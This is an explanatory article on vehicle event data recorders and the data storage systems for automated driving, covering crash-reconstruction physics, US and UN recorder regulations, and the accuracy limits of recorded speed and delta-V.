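# Event Data Recorders and Crash Reconstruction for Automated Vehicles

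## Crash recorders, automated driving and reconstruction

An event data recorder (EDR) is a function in a car, usually part of the airbag control module, that saves a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash. Crash reconstruction, which is older, infers how a crash unfolded from physical traces, recordings and the laws of motion. Investigators have combined the two since the 1990s, when carmakers began to give outsiders access to their airbag modules. Automated vehicles add a new kind of evidence because they carry cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and their computers track nearby road users. After a crash, there may be no driver to interview, but the vehicle may hold far more data than any EDR.

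### Reconstruction before recorders

A crash investigator in 1970 worked from the road, the wrecks and what people remembered. The useful measurements were the length of the tyre marks, the point of impact, where the vehicles came to rest and how deeply their bodywork was crushed. The investigator used these to work backwards from rest to impact and then, as far as the marks allowed, to the moments before.

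Investigators can estimate a car's speed from the length of its skid marks. A car that skids to a stop on locked wheels loses all its kinetic energy to friction, so ½mv² = μmgd, where m is the car's mass, v its speed when the skid began, μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, g the acceleration of gravity and d the length of the skid. The mass cancels, so v = √(2μgd). A 30-metre skid on dry asphalt with μ at 0.7 gives about 73 km/h. If μ were actually 0.6 or 0.8, the speed would be 68 or 78 km/h, which is why investigators examined the road surface carefully. A New York magistrate accepted a speed estimate of this kind as early as 1940.

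Investigators use momentum to reconstruct the collision itself. The impact is so short and violent that friction with the road hardly matters, and the total momentum of the two vehicles is the same just after it as just before. Suppose a car of 1,500 kg runs into a stationary one of 1,200 kg, and the two slide on together for 12 metres with their wheels locked. The skid formula gives a shared speed of about 46 km/h just after impact. Conservation of momentum then gives the striking car's speed before impact as 46 × 2,700 / 1,500, or about 83 km/h. The striking car has therefore lost 37 km/h and the other has gained 46 km/h. A vehicle's change in velocity during an impact is called its delta-V, and it is a common measure of how severe a crash was for the people inside. Crush damage offers a separate check, since crash tests show how much energy it takes to push in the front of a given model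 by a given depth.

These methods work well for reconstructing the impact but poorly for reconstructing what happened before it. For example, gentle braking may leave no tire marks, which makes it indistinguishable from no braking on the road surface.

Antilock brakes and electronic stability control leave reconstructionists fewer skid marks to measure. A locked wheel smears rubber along the road, but antilock brakes release and reapply the pressure many times a second to keep the wheel turning, so the mark is faint, broken or absent. Electronic stability control brakes single wheels to stop a car from spinning, which prevents many of the curved marks that a sideways slide would leave. *EDR in Europe*, an overview by the European accident-data group EUDARTS, gives this loss of measurable skid marks as a reason for wanting recorded data. Specialists have not always agreed on how to read the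 marks that remain. *Full-Scale Testing and Analysis of Tractor-Trailer Braking Performance With and Without Trailer Anti-Lock Brakes* (Ball, Danaher and Buss, 2010) reports braking tests run after a fatal crash exposed disagreement over how antilock brakes affect a trailer's handling and skid marks.

### From airbag module to standard equipment

Crash recorders developed from the airbag controller, which has to measure deceleration to decide whether to fire the bag and needs little more to store some of those measurements. Lange, Kelly and colleagues, in *Data Requirements for Post-Crash Analyses*, trace the practice to a General Motors test fleet of 1,000 cars in 1973 and some production models the following year. Early recorders typically stored 100 to 150 milliseconds of the impact, along with the airbag's timing, the state of its warning lamp and whether the driver was buckled up. They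 calculated delta-V by adding up the measured acceleration over time.

General Motors gave safety researchers access to the data in some 1994 models. In some 1999 models, it added a record of speed, engine revolutions, throttle and brake-switch status over the five seconds before impact, the information that reconstruction had most lacked. The record covered five seconds because that was how much would fit into the spare memory of the existing module, not because a study of crashes had supported that length. Lange and colleagues called it "an opportunistic usage of available capacity".

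They also use the physics that investigators apply to skid marks to show that a five-second record can miss the start of a crash. In their example, an automated vehicle travelling at 85 mph (137 km/h) meets a slippery surface with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.2, slides off the road and hits a tree at 20 mph. The slide covers about 1,140 feet (350 metres) and takes 15 seconds, so a five-second record would begin ten seconds after the car lost its grip. They offer this extreme case as an upper bound.

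An EDR holds data in temporary memory and writes them to permanent memory only when an event is severe enough, so it does not keep a history of the drive (*Event Data Recorders*, a 2024 rule of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, NHTSA). The trigger for saving is typically a change of speed beyond a set threshold or the firing of an airbag. Capacitors power the transfer because the crash may cut off the battery.

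In the United States, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006) set common requirements for the recorders that carmakers were already fitting by choice, but the agency has never made them compulsory. It proposed to do so in 2012 and withdrew the proposal in 2019 because nearly every new car had one anyway. NHTSA estimates that about 64% of model year 2005 light vehicles and 92% of 2010 ones had some form of EDR, and that 99.5% of 2021 models had one that met the federal standard. The European Union has made EDRs compulsory. According to EUDARTS Group, the requirement took effect in July 2022 for new types of car and July 2024 for all newly registered cars, with trucks and buses following between 2026 and 2029.

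### Driver assistance and automated driving

Vehicles on the road now use two kinds of automation, which can look identical from outside. Driver assistance steers, brakes or accelerates, but a human driver must supervise and remains responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, without moment-to-moment human supervision. The engineering society SAE International classifies driver assistance as levels 1 and 2 and ADS as levels 3 to 5. At level 3, a person must still be ready to resume driving when the system sends a takeover request. At levels 4 and 5, the system must reach a safe state without human help.

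Regulators also distinguish driver assistance from automated driving systems (ADS). *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers only assistance. The first global rules for ADS followed in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that they require every vehicle with an ADS to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the rules as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185.

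Engineers designed the EDR around a human driver. Its pre-crash data show what the car did and how the driver used the pedals and steering wheel, and the investigator can usually ask the driver why. When an ADS is driving an empty car, the EDR may show that the brakes came on less than a second before impact, but the reason they did not come on sooner lies in the software. Lange and colleagues sort the missing evidence into sensor data, classification data (how the vehicle interpreted what it sensed) and decisional data (the path it planned and the commands it issued), and argue that a full evaluation needs all three.

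With nobody on board, the vehicle's data may be the only record from inside it. A group from the engineering institute IEEE had this in mind when it told American regulators that a DSSAD provides a "Scientific Witness" that can distinguish human from machine operation, a comment summarised in NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026). The phrase is a little generous, because a recorder holds only what its designers chose in advance to store, while an investigator can ask a witness new questions.

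After a crash under driver assistance, there is a driver to interview, but the American EDR standard does not require a record of whether the assistance was on. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious US crashes, told NHTSA that fully understanding such crashes would take more pre-crash data than the standard requires. NHTSA replied in its 2024 rule that the matter was out of scope and that it might return to it later.

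### Three recorders compared

The UN working group on recorders set out to fill the gap for automated driving systems (ADS). Its co-chair Doherty (2021) explained in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* that the data should make it possible to establish the cause of a crash and identify the status of both the automated system and the driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises the two resulting layers of data: a list of time-stamped events, such as when someone switched the ADS on or off, and denser data around a trigger such as a collision.

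A DSSAD also responds to crashes that an EDR can miss. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of work for the British government, Chen and Hynd (2025) point out that a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may affect the car too little to trigger its EDR. They put the usual threshold at airbag deployment. The American definition of a trigger is somewhat wider, but an EDR can still miss these collisions because a person weighs so much less than a car that even a fatal impact may barely change the car's speed.

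The manufacturer also keeps its own detailed record, the ADS log, of sensor data, detections, plans and commands. It is far larger than any record the law requires. Lange and colleagues help explain why. A lidar's raw output is a cloud of measured points that takes up a great deal of storage, while a simple geometric description of an object the software found in it takes very little. Those descriptions make up the object list, the system's running list of detected objects with their estimated type, position and velocity.

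| | EDR | DSSAD | ADS log |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | To show how the vehicle moved and how its restraints worked in a crash | To show when the ADS was driving, what it did and how it responded to an event | To let the manufacturer develop, check and repair its system |
| **Contents** | Speed, accelerator, brake, delta-V, seat belts, airbags; often steering and stability control; no sound or video | Time-stamped events (ADS on or off, takeover requests, faults, emergency manoeuvres); around a trigger, also vehicle motion, sensor information and images | Sensor data, object lists, planned paths, commands to brakes and steering |
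| **Duration** | Usually 5 seconds before the crash, plus the impact; 20 seconds on new US vehicles, in stages from 2028 to 2031 | Events as they occur; detailed data for some seconds either side of a trigger | No common rule; the manufacturer decides |
| **Who can read it** | In the US, anyone with a commercially available tool and the owner's consent or legal authority | Authorised parties, through a standard interface; ADS on/off events also appear on the vehicle's display | The manufacturer, and those who obtain the data from it |

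GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group agreed in 2026 to make images a mandatory DSSAD entry, covering the period from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, data-protection rules may restrict who sees the times of the on/off events, and without those times an investigator cannot tell whether the ADS was on when the crash happened.

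### Five claims, in order of difficulty

People use these records to support quite different claims, which an invented case helps to separate. A car under ADS control is travelling at 40 km/h along a dark street when it hits a cyclist who has come out from behind a parked van.

The easiest claims to establish are about how fast the car was going, when it slowed and by how much. The car's sensors measured these directly, and the investigator can check the figures against damage and rest positions, as investigators did in 1970.

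Assessing a claim about control means determining who or what was driving. This is usually easy if the car was empty. If someone was in the driver's seat, control may have passed between the person and the ADS in the last seconds before the crash, or the person may have braked while the ADS was still steering. The investigator therefore needs the order of events as well as a record that the ADS was on.

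Perception is harder to reconstruct because the evidence comes from the software under investigation. If the automated driving system mistook a cyclist for part of a van, its object list will contain a van and no cyclist. The list records what the system computed, so it is poor evidence of what was actually on the road. To find out whether the cyclist was detectable, investigators need the underlying sensor data or evidence from outside the car.

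The host vehicle (the one carrying the recorder) can record the cyclist's conduct only from outside, from one angle, and after the van no longer blocks the view. It can estimate the cyclist's path and speed, but it has no sensor on the bicycle's brakes. If the other party had been a car, that car's EDR could have helped, provided the investigator could synchronize the two recordings. For this reason, Lange and colleagues recommend an absolute clock such as GPS time.

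Whether the crash was avoidable is the hardest question to answer, because a recorder can't store what would have happened otherwise. The investigator has to rerun the reconstructed crash in a counterfactual simulation with one thing changed, and the result can depend on a small assumption. If the cyclist came into view 23 metres ahead, a car travelling at 40 km/h with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.7 would need about 9 metres to stop once it was braking fully. A driver who reacts in 1.1 seconds travels 12 metres before braking and stops in time. One who takes 1.5 seconds travels nearly 17 metres and hits the cyclist at about 22 km/h. The car's data can't establish which driver is the right comparison. The UN's 2026 rules call for an ADS to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, but they don't specify that driver's reaction time. Any errors in the earlier findings, from the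 car's speed to the moment the cyclist became visible, also carry over into the simulation.

### What happened and who is answerable

Even a complete reconstruction of what happened does not settle who is at fault, because fault depends on the duties that law and contract impose. Chen and Hynd conflate the two when they write that a DSSAD record of the ADS in control would establish the liability of the manufacturer or, in Great Britain, of the "Authorised Self-Driving Entity", the company that answers for the vehicle's automated driving. The record shows only that the ADS was driving, and a country with different law could draw a different conclusion from identical data. An ADS can also be in control without being to blame. If it is holding a car still at a red light and another driver runs into the back of the car, the DSSAD will show the ADS in control throughout.

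## What an event data recorder measures, and how accurately

Evidence of how a car moved before and during a crash usually comes from its EDR, whether a person or an ADS was driving. A printout might give the car's speed as 71 km/h two seconds before impact. The accuracy of both figures depends on which part of the car supplied the speed, how often the recorder sampled it and what happened to the data during the crash.

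### From buffer to permanent memory

While the car is running, the EDR copies readings such as speed and brake status into a buffer, a block of working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The buffer has room for one crash record. Once it is full, each new reading replaces the oldest. A recorder that follows the original American standard therefore holds only the last five seconds of driving, as 11 readings of speed, 11 of accelerator position and so on. Unless something makes the recorder save these readings, they are overwritten within a few seconds and cannot be recovered.

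The airbag controller monitors the car's acceleration for signs of a crash. When it detects them, it sets "time zero", the reference point for timing the data recorded before and during the impact. Under 49 CFR Part 563, the American EDR regulation as NHTSA (2011) revised it, time zero is when the controller's crash-detection software is activated. In cars where that software runs continuously, time zero is when forward speed changes by more than 0.8 km/h within 20 milliseconds. That is about 1.1 g (1.1 times the acceleration of gravity), slightly more than ordinary tyres can produce by braking.

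Once time zero is fixed, the recorder saves the event only if it also passes the trigger. In Part 563, the trigger is either a change in velocity of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or the firing of a single-use restraint, such as an airbag. Braking alone cannot reach the velocity threshold because, on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.7, the tyres can slow the car by only about 3.7 km/h in 150 milliseconds. Hitting an obstacle in the road may be enough.

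During the impact, the recorder logs the accumulated delta-V every 10 milliseconds for up to a quarter of a second. The processor then copies the record into flash memory or an older equivalent, which keeps its contents without power. The capacitors that fire the airbags also power this copying. The last entry in the file indicates whether the recording is complete, which can alert an investigator if the power ran out partway through.

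Part 563 requires the recorder to lock the data from an airbag deployment so that no later event can overwrite them, but it does not require locking for milder events. If the memory is full when another mild event occurs, the manufacturer may choose whether the recorder replaces an unlocked record or ignores the new event. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), which sets the requirements for EDRs in Europe, requires memory for at least three events. It also requires the recorder to lock a wider class of events, including any firing of a one-use restraint, and forbids any means of switching the recorder off.

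The record in a wrecked car may therefore belong to a different crash. Field investigators working for NHTSA found 720 stored events that were unrelated to the crash they were investigating. On average, the car's ignition had been through 3,766 cycles since the older event, which at six or seven cycles a day is more than a year and a half. Both regulations require the recorder to store the ignition count at the time of the event so that investigators can compare it with the count at the time of the download. Counts of 4,812 and 4,813 would mean the record is recent, while a gap of a thousand would mean it almost certainly describes a different event.

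### What the American and UN rules cover

Part 563 lists 15 elements that every EDR must record and sets the format for others that manufacturers may choose to record. The UN regulation requires most of the optional elements if the car has a working sensor for them, and adds the state of several driver-assistance functions.

| | US Part 563 | UN Regulation 160 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Change of 8 km/h within 150 ms, forwards or backwards (also sideways if the EDR records lateral delta-V); firing of a one-use restraint | Change of more than 8 km/h within 150 ms, lengthwise or sideways; firing of a one-use restraint; activation of an external pedestrian-protection system |
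| **Speed** | Required, ±1 km/h | Required, ±1 km/h |
| **Accelerator and brake pedals** | Required; accelerator ±5%, brake on or off | Same |
| **Steering, engine revolutions, antilock brakes, stability control** | Only if the manufacturer records them | Required |
| **Delta-V** | Lengthwise required, sideways optional; ±10% | Both required unless the EDR records detailed acceleration; ±10% |
| **Yaw rate and acceleration before the crash** | Not listed | Required |
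| **Driver assistance** | Not listed | State of automatic emergency braking, cruise control, lane warning and automated steering functions |
| **Pre-crash period** | 5 seconds, 2 samples a second; 20 seconds, 10 samples a second under the new rule | 5 seconds, 2 samples a second |
| **Left out** | Audio and video | Audio and video; location; date and time; driver's details; vehicle identification number |

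Several of these entries are narrower than their names suggest. The brake entry records the state of a switch at the pedal, so it shows whether someone pressed the pedal but not how hard. The SAE committee on event data recorders pointed out to NHTSA that a foot resting lightly on the pedal, or a tap to cancel cruise control, can also register as braking. The throttle entry records the acceleration the driver requested. If an ADS applies the brakes without moving the pedal, the EDR could record "brake off" while the car is slowing hard, and an investigator would have to infer the braking from the drop in recorded speed.

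The ±1 km/h tolerance for speed applies to what both regulations call "speed, vehicle indicated", the figure from whichever subsystem the manufacturer designates to measure the car's speed over the ground. On a literal reading, a recorder meets the tolerance if it stores that figure correctly, even when the wheels are skidding and the figure is wrong. The tolerances also apply only within the physical sensor's range. If an impact is too violent for the accelerometer to measure, the manufacturer has to report when the reading first went out of range, but the data beyond that range is lost.

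The UN exclusions of date, time and location protect drivers' privacy, but without this information the record alone cannot show that the car was at the crash, and it cannot be matched by time to traffic camera footage. The investigator has to make those connections using the ignition count and the physical damage.

### Collisions that leave no record

The 8 km/h trigger suits collisions between cars, but it can miss some of them, so an empty recorder suggests a mild collision without proving one. Because Part 563 applies the threshold to each direction separately, an impact that changes a car's velocity by 7 km/h lengthwise and 7 km/h sideways need not trigger the recorder, even though the combined change is 9.9 km/h. Of 3,960 American vehicles whose recorders NHTSA's investigators read after a single impact, 266 had no recorded event, and most of those impacts were mild. In a statistical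 model of the same crashes, a car of model year 2013 or later had a 93% chance of having saved a record when another vehicle struck it from the front or side at a reconstructed delta-V of 8 km/h. The chance was 79% when the car was struck from behind. It was higher for Toyotas, probably because their recorders trigger earlier than the regulation requires. The true chances for all makes are probably somewhat higher than these figures, because reconstructions tend to overestimate delta-V in mild impacts.

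A collision with a pedestrian is much less likely to trigger the recorder. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, and the pedestrian ends up moving at the same speed as the car. By conservation of momentum, their shared speed is 50 × 1,500 / 1,575, or 47.6 km/h, so the car loses only 2.4 km/h. To lose 8 km/h, it would have to be travelling at 168 km/h. Hard braking throughout the impact could slow the car by up to another 3.7 km/h in the same 150 milliseconds, but it would still need to be travelling at about 90 km/h. Airbags seldom deploy either, because the impact poses little danger to the occupants.

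Staged collisions show that the recorders in older cars can miss a pedestrian impact. Fugger and colleagues (2004) drove four General Motors vehicles into a pedestrian dummy 37 times, at speeds from 8 to 63 km/h, and obtained event data from 16 of the tests. Those recorders predate Part 563 and its trigger, so the proportion does not apply to newer models. A collision with a motorcycle is more likely to register because a motorcycle is heavier. When Beck and colleagues (2006) ran a braking Chevrolet into a stationary motorcycle with a dummy rider, the recorder saved an event at 43 km/h but not at about 19 km/h.

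The UN regulation partly addresses the problem through its extra trigger. Some cars have devices outside the cabin that deploy to soften the blow to a pedestrian or cyclist. When such a device activates, the EDR must save the event and lock it, however little the car has slowed. The record covers speed, pedals, steering and automatic braking, but the regulation does not require delta-V, which would be tiny anyway. However, UNECE does not require cars to have these devices, so a car without one can kill a pedestrian at 50 km/h, save nothing and still comply fully.

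In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister institute suggested letting automatic emergency braking trigger the recorder, but NHTSA ruled the idea outside the scope of its 2024 rule. The UN working group has taken it further. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* summarises a 2026 proposal with separate triggers for automatic braking in response to a pedestrian, a bicycle or a motor vehicle, and a record of the estimated time to collision in steps of a tenth of a second. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that another draft provides for a braking event and a collision that overlap within 300 milliseconds. These triggers would capture many of the collisions that recorders now miss. They would not capture a collision with a pedestrian the car never detected, which investigators particularly want to understand, because the car would not have braked automatically. A car with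 an ADS should have another chance to record such a collision, because its DSSAD has its own triggers.

### Five seconds or twenty

Even when a recorder saves an event, it keeps only a few seconds of data from before the crash. NHTSA proposed eight seconds in 2004 but settled on five in 2006, partly because it feared overloading the recorder's processor. In 2015, Congress ordered the agency to find out how much time investigators need. NHTSA commissioned researchers at Virginia Tech, who studied rear-end, intersection and road-departure crashes, which together make up about 70% of passenger-vehicle crashes.

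In the first phase, the researchers used EDR records from real crashes to find how often the driver's response had already begun when the record started. This happened most often with steering. NHTSA reports that a five-second record began too late to show the start of steering in 88% of road departures, 80% of rear-end collisions and 64% of collisions at intersections. The researchers counted the start as missed whenever the wheel was already off centre in the earliest sample, which probably inflates these figures by including some drivers who were simply following a bend. The SAE committee raised a limitation that could make the figures too low. Some older recorders registered steering only in steps of 16 degrees, so they could miss a smaller movement that mattered at high speed.

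An EDR cannot show how much longer its record should have been. In the second phase, the researchers therefore measured how long the relevant manoeuvres took from start to finish, using data from two studies in which volunteers drove instrumented cars in everyday life for months.

| Type of crash | What the researchers timed | Half of cases took no longer than | 90% of cases took no longer than |
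|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | Time to closest approach | 4.5 s | 12.3 s |
| Intersection | Approach and crossing | 12.6–15.1 s | 16.0–18.6 s |
| Road departure | Drift out of lane to recovery | 3.2 s | 6.0 s |

The ranges for intersections run from two-lane to seven-lane roads. The new requirement is 20 seconds because that covers at least 90% of cases in every row. This figure depends heavily on intersections, and without them 12.3 seconds would have met the same standard. NHTSA also states that a five-second record captures less than 1% of "total intersection event time", while 20 seconds captures 95%. These percentages make sense as the share of crossings that fit entirely within the record. They cannot literally be shares of time, since five seconds is about a third of a fifteen-second crossing.

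The SAE committee objected mainly that the study timed driver behaviour but never showed that a longer record would help find the cause of a crash. It argued that the extra seconds would in most cases show a car cruising, and that the cars in the study lacked newer safety systems, which might have intervened within the last five seconds. General Motors, which had already moved to eight seconds voluntarily, said eight was more than sufficient. NHTSA answered that antilock brakes in the instrumented cars had activated between two and nine seconds before the crash. The agency's case is strongest for intersections, where five seconds of data can show an investigator that a car entered at 40 km/h, but perhaps not whether it had stopped at the line first.

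In December 2024 the agency adopted a rule that lengthens the required recording from five seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from two samples a second (2 Hz) to ten (10 Hz). It covers seven elements: speed, accelerator, brake, engine revolutions, antilock braking, stability control and steering. The last four are still required only of recorders that store them. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the record will cover the last 400 metres of road instead of 100, with samples 2 metres apart instead of 10.

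The higher sampling rate may matter as much as the longer recording. A 0.3-second jab at the brake can fall entirely between two samples at 2 Hz, but should appear in about three samples at 10 Hz. The higher rate also improves the estimate of impact speed. A car braking at 0.7 g loses about 12 km/h in half a second, so the last sample at 2 Hz can overstate impact speed by that much. At 10 Hz, the error shrinks to about 2.5 km/h.

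These figures hold only if each sample was taken at the time on its label, which neither regulation guarantees. The recorder does not synchronise its pre-crash samples with the crash data, and both regulations allow a reading labelled one second before time zero to come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before time zero and time zero. A car at 20 m/s travels 22 metres in that time. The 2024 rule does not change this allowance. The speed, brake and steering samples are not necessarily synchronised with one another either, although NHTSA expects the higher sampling rate to reduce the uncertainty. A difference of one sample therefore may not reliably show whether the driver braked before or after swerving.

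Manufacturers objected to the cost. NHTSA calculated that going from 11 samples to 201 for each of seven elements takes 1,330 extra bytes per event, which is trivial. General Motors calculated that its record would grow from about 720 bytes to 8,260, and that it needed three such records. Both figures can be right, because GM's recorder stores 46 pre-crash elements and the company preferred to sample them all at the same rate, which the rule does not require. More data also take longer to write, so some designs need larger capacitors and perhaps a new circuit board and housing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, put the cost at $5.40 a vehicle plus $8.4 million in development for each manufacturer. NHTSA estimated between $0.87 a vehicle for new software and $2.20 where the hardware also had to change.

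The 2024 rule would have applied to nearly all new cars with EDRs from September 2027. In May 2026, after petitions from the Alliance, SAE and Fiat Chrysler, NHTSA replaced that date with a phase-in. A quarter of each manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, half from September 2029, three quarters from September 2030 and all from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

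Carmakers and suppliers argued that they finish the software for a new model about 18 months before production, and that the old date would have forced them to redesign recorders midway through a model's life. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that over 99% of vehicles already had EDRs, that the change needed little more than software and some memory, and that nearly 41,000 people had died on American roads in 2023. It noted that full compliance in 2031 would come more than a decade after Congress's deadline for the rule. The IEEE engineers' group also opposed the delay and thought the memory requirement was small.

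The deciding factor seems to have been that American carmakers don't have to fit an EDR at all. The Alliance warned that companies might turn the recorder off where a redesign was not feasible in time. In 2024 NHTSA wrote that it did not share this concern and that nobody had given compelling reasons for a phase-in, but in 2026 it cited the same risk as a reason for delay. It estimates that the new timetable saves the industry between $36 million and $90 million over four years, but it has never been able to quantify the safety benefits of the longer record. A car built in August 2031 may still hold only a five-second record, and cars like it will be involved in crashes for many years after that.

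The UN regulation still requires five seconds of data at 2 Hz. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*, the next set of amendments would increase some sample rates.

### Errors in recorded speed

Engineers test a recorder by driving or crashing a car that also carries independent instruments, then comparing the two sets of measurements. Niehoff and colleagues (2005) did this in 37 laboratory crash tests of cars from the early 2000s and found an average error of 1.1% in pre-crash speed. Tsoi and colleagues (2013) found an error of 1% in 41 frontal tests of 2012 models. At 60 km/h, a 1% error is about 0.6 km/h, which is far smaller than the error an investigator could expect when estimating speed from skid marks.

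In laboratory tests, a car usually approaches the barrier at a steady speed, which is the easiest condition for the recorder. Most EDRs take their speed from the rotation of the driven wheels or the transmission's output shaft. The car's computer multiplies the rate of rotation by the tyre's radius, which gives the car's actual speed only if the tyre rolls without slipping.

A wheel slips under hard braking, which makes the recorded speed too low. The slip ratio is s = (v − ωr)/v, where v is the car's true speed, ω the wheel's angular speed and r its radius. The recorded speed is (1 − s) times the true speed. At 15% slip, a car doing 80 km/h records 68 km/h, and a fully locked wheel would give zero. A wheel that spins under acceleration makes the recorded speed too high. In braking tests by Ruth and Reust (2009) and by Ruth and Daily (2014), the worst readings were about 19 km/h too low at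 56 km/h and 11 km/h too low at 80 km/h. The error is greatest when the brakes first take hold, and it tends to shrink once the antilock system starts releasing and reapplying them.

An investigator can sometimes spot the problem in the record. If the speed drops by 19 km/h between two samples half a second apart, the car would have to slow at about 1.1 g, which is more than most tyres can manage on dry asphalt, so part of the drop must come from slip. UN records allow a further check because they include the car's acceleration in the seconds before the crash.

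Sliding causes a different error, because the wheels register only the part of the car's motion in the direction they roll. If the car is travelling at 80 km/h but its wheels point 30 degrees away from its path, they turn as if it were doing 80 × cos 30°, or 69 km/h. At 90 degrees they may hardly turn at all. In Lange and colleagues' example of a car sliding off an icy road into a tree, the recorded speed could therefore be badly wrong for much of the slide, and a 20-second record would mostly add more wrong figures. Fitting tyres 5% larger than the originals also makes the recorded speed about 5% low, because the wheels turn fewer times per kilometre.

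Small errors also add up when an investigator uses speed to work out position. To find where the car was 20 seconds before impact, the investigator sums speed over time, working backwards from the point of collision. A constant 1% error in speed misplaces the car by 4 metres over a distance of 400 metres, which may be enough to make it unclear whether the car slowed down before or after a stop line.

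### Errors in recorded delta-V

The recorder calculates delta-V by summing acceleration measured by an accelerometer inside the airbag module, so wheel slip does not affect it. Any gaps or errors in those measurements carry into the total. In frontal crashes, Niehoff and colleagues found an average error of 6%, and Tsoi and colleagues found 6.6%. Both are within the 10% that Part 563 and the UN regulation allow, which for a delta-V of 40 km/h is a range of 36 to 44 km/h.

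In published comparisons covering 401 impacts, most recorders gave a delta-V below the laboratory measurement. This is partly because many recorders start calculating delta-V only once deceleration reaches about 2 g, so they miss the first moments of the impact. Some crashes also lasted longer than early EDRs could record. Less often, a recorder continues for too long and counts the drag of the tyres on the road as part of the collision.

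In very mild impacts, the unrecorded start of an impact can be a large share of the whole. Correia and colleagues (2001) ran two Chevrolets into each other at 2.6 to 8.4 km/h. Most of the tests produced no recorded event, and the three that did gave a delta-V 1.3 to 2.2 km/h too low, an error of up to 44%. A large percentage error can therefore amount to walking pace or less, but it may still matter a good deal in a dispute over whether a low-speed bump could have injured someone's neck.

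Violent impacts produce a larger error, called clipping, when the deceleration exceeds the sensor's range. The accelerometers in airbag modules commonly read no higher than 40 to 50 g. If the deceleration peaks at 60 g for 10 milliseconds, a sensor limited to 50 g misses 10 g for that time, or about 3.5 km/h of delta-V. In a test for Toyota, the engineering firm Exponent (2011) drove a Lexus into a barrier at about 80 km/h, and the recorded delta-V was about 32 km/h too low. Clipping was probably only part of the cause, because the floor had buckled under the airbag module and broken its mounting, so the sensor no longer moved with the rest of the car. An investigator should therefore check where the module sits in the wreck before relying on its data, especially after the most severe crashes.

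An angled impact can also make the recorded delta-V too low, because some recorders measure only along the length of the car. If the force is 40 degrees off that axis, the recorded delta-V is the true value times cos 40°, or 77% of it. If the recorder also measures sideways, the investigator can combine the two measurements using Pythagoras's theorem, but the sideways measurement is optional in the United States.

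Even with both, the readings can be inaccurate if the car spins during the impact, because the module is rarely at the car's centre of gravity and so moves differently from the car as a whole. Haight and Haight (2013) found unusually large discrepancies of this kind in tests where only the front corner of the car hit the barrier, and corrected them using video of the rotation. Ishikawa and colleagues (2009) found that the recorded delta-V was 29% too low in a Japanese test in which a car ran into a pole. The 6% average from full frontal tests is therefore a poor guide to crashes that involve a pole or only a corner of the car.

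The software that turns the stored data into a printout can introduce errors too. Ruth and Tsoi (2014) found clearly inaccurate results when they used a 2013 retrieval tool to read data from some 2010 to 2012 Hyundai and Kia models, built before the makers had to meet Part 563. When Lawrence and Wilkinson (2005) reread data from earlier Ford crash tests with revised software, the largest underestimate of delta-V fell from 1.8 km/h to 1.3 km/h, although the stored data had not changed. Careful investigators therefore keep the original data file as well as the printout.

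The older method of estimating delta-V from crush damage is generally less accurate. In 2,900 American crashes with both figures, NHTSA's estimates from damage averaged 18% below the recorder's. They were about 11% higher than the recorder's in impacts under 16 km/h and 20% lower in harder ones, and they varied too much for a simple correction to fix. Recorders themselves tend to read low, so the damage estimates for the harder crashes were probably even further below the true delta-V. An investigator who uses one car's delta-V to infer the speed of another would do better to start from the EDR's figure, as long as the crash didn't exceed the sensor's range or dislodge the module.

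## What recorders for automated driving must store

Much of an EDR's record describes the use of pedals, which nobody presses when an ADS is driving. The DSSAD covers what the EDR leaves out. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, introduced its log of time-stamped events, such as the moment the ADS took control. UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which regulators voted on in June 2026, keep the log and add a detailed recording, including images, around a trigger.

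### The event log

Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021. It covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first up to 60 km/h and now up to 130 km/h, so control may pass between the ADS and the driver several times in one trip. For each relevant event, the DSSAD stores what happened, why, and the date and time to within a second.

| Event | Reasons or details the log distinguishes |
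|---|---|
| **Activation** | None |
| **Deactivation** | Driver used the off switch, or overrode the system with the steering wheel, accelerator or brake |
| **Takeover request** | Planned event, such as the end of the motorway; unplanned event; driver absent, unbelted or unresponsive; system failure |
| **Emergency manoeuvre** | Start and end |
| **Fallback** | ADS begins to bring the car to a stop because nobody has taken over |
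| **Failure** | Severe fault in the ADS, or a fault elsewhere in the vehicle |
| **Collision** | EDR trigger, or a collision the car detected |

Each entry takes only a few bytes, so the DSSAD can store a long driving history, while the EDR stores only seconds. When the memory is full, each new entry replaces the oldest.

A log might show a takeover request at 14:03:10, a deactivation through the steering wheel at 14:03:16 and a detected collision at 14:03:17. The driver took over very shortly before the crash, but the exact interval is unknown because the clock is only accurate to a second. At 130 km/h, a car covers 36 metres in one second. Regulation 157 does require entries that share a timestamp to keep their order.

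The log is also hard to interpret if the events it records are not clearly defined. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, pointed out that the new ADS rules do not clearly define when a deactivation started by the system begins. GlobalAutoRegs summarises their proposal, under which an early notice telling the person to get ready would not count as the start. If the notice comes 20 seconds before the handover and the actual request ten seconds before, the choice of definition changes the time the person appears to have had by a factor of two.

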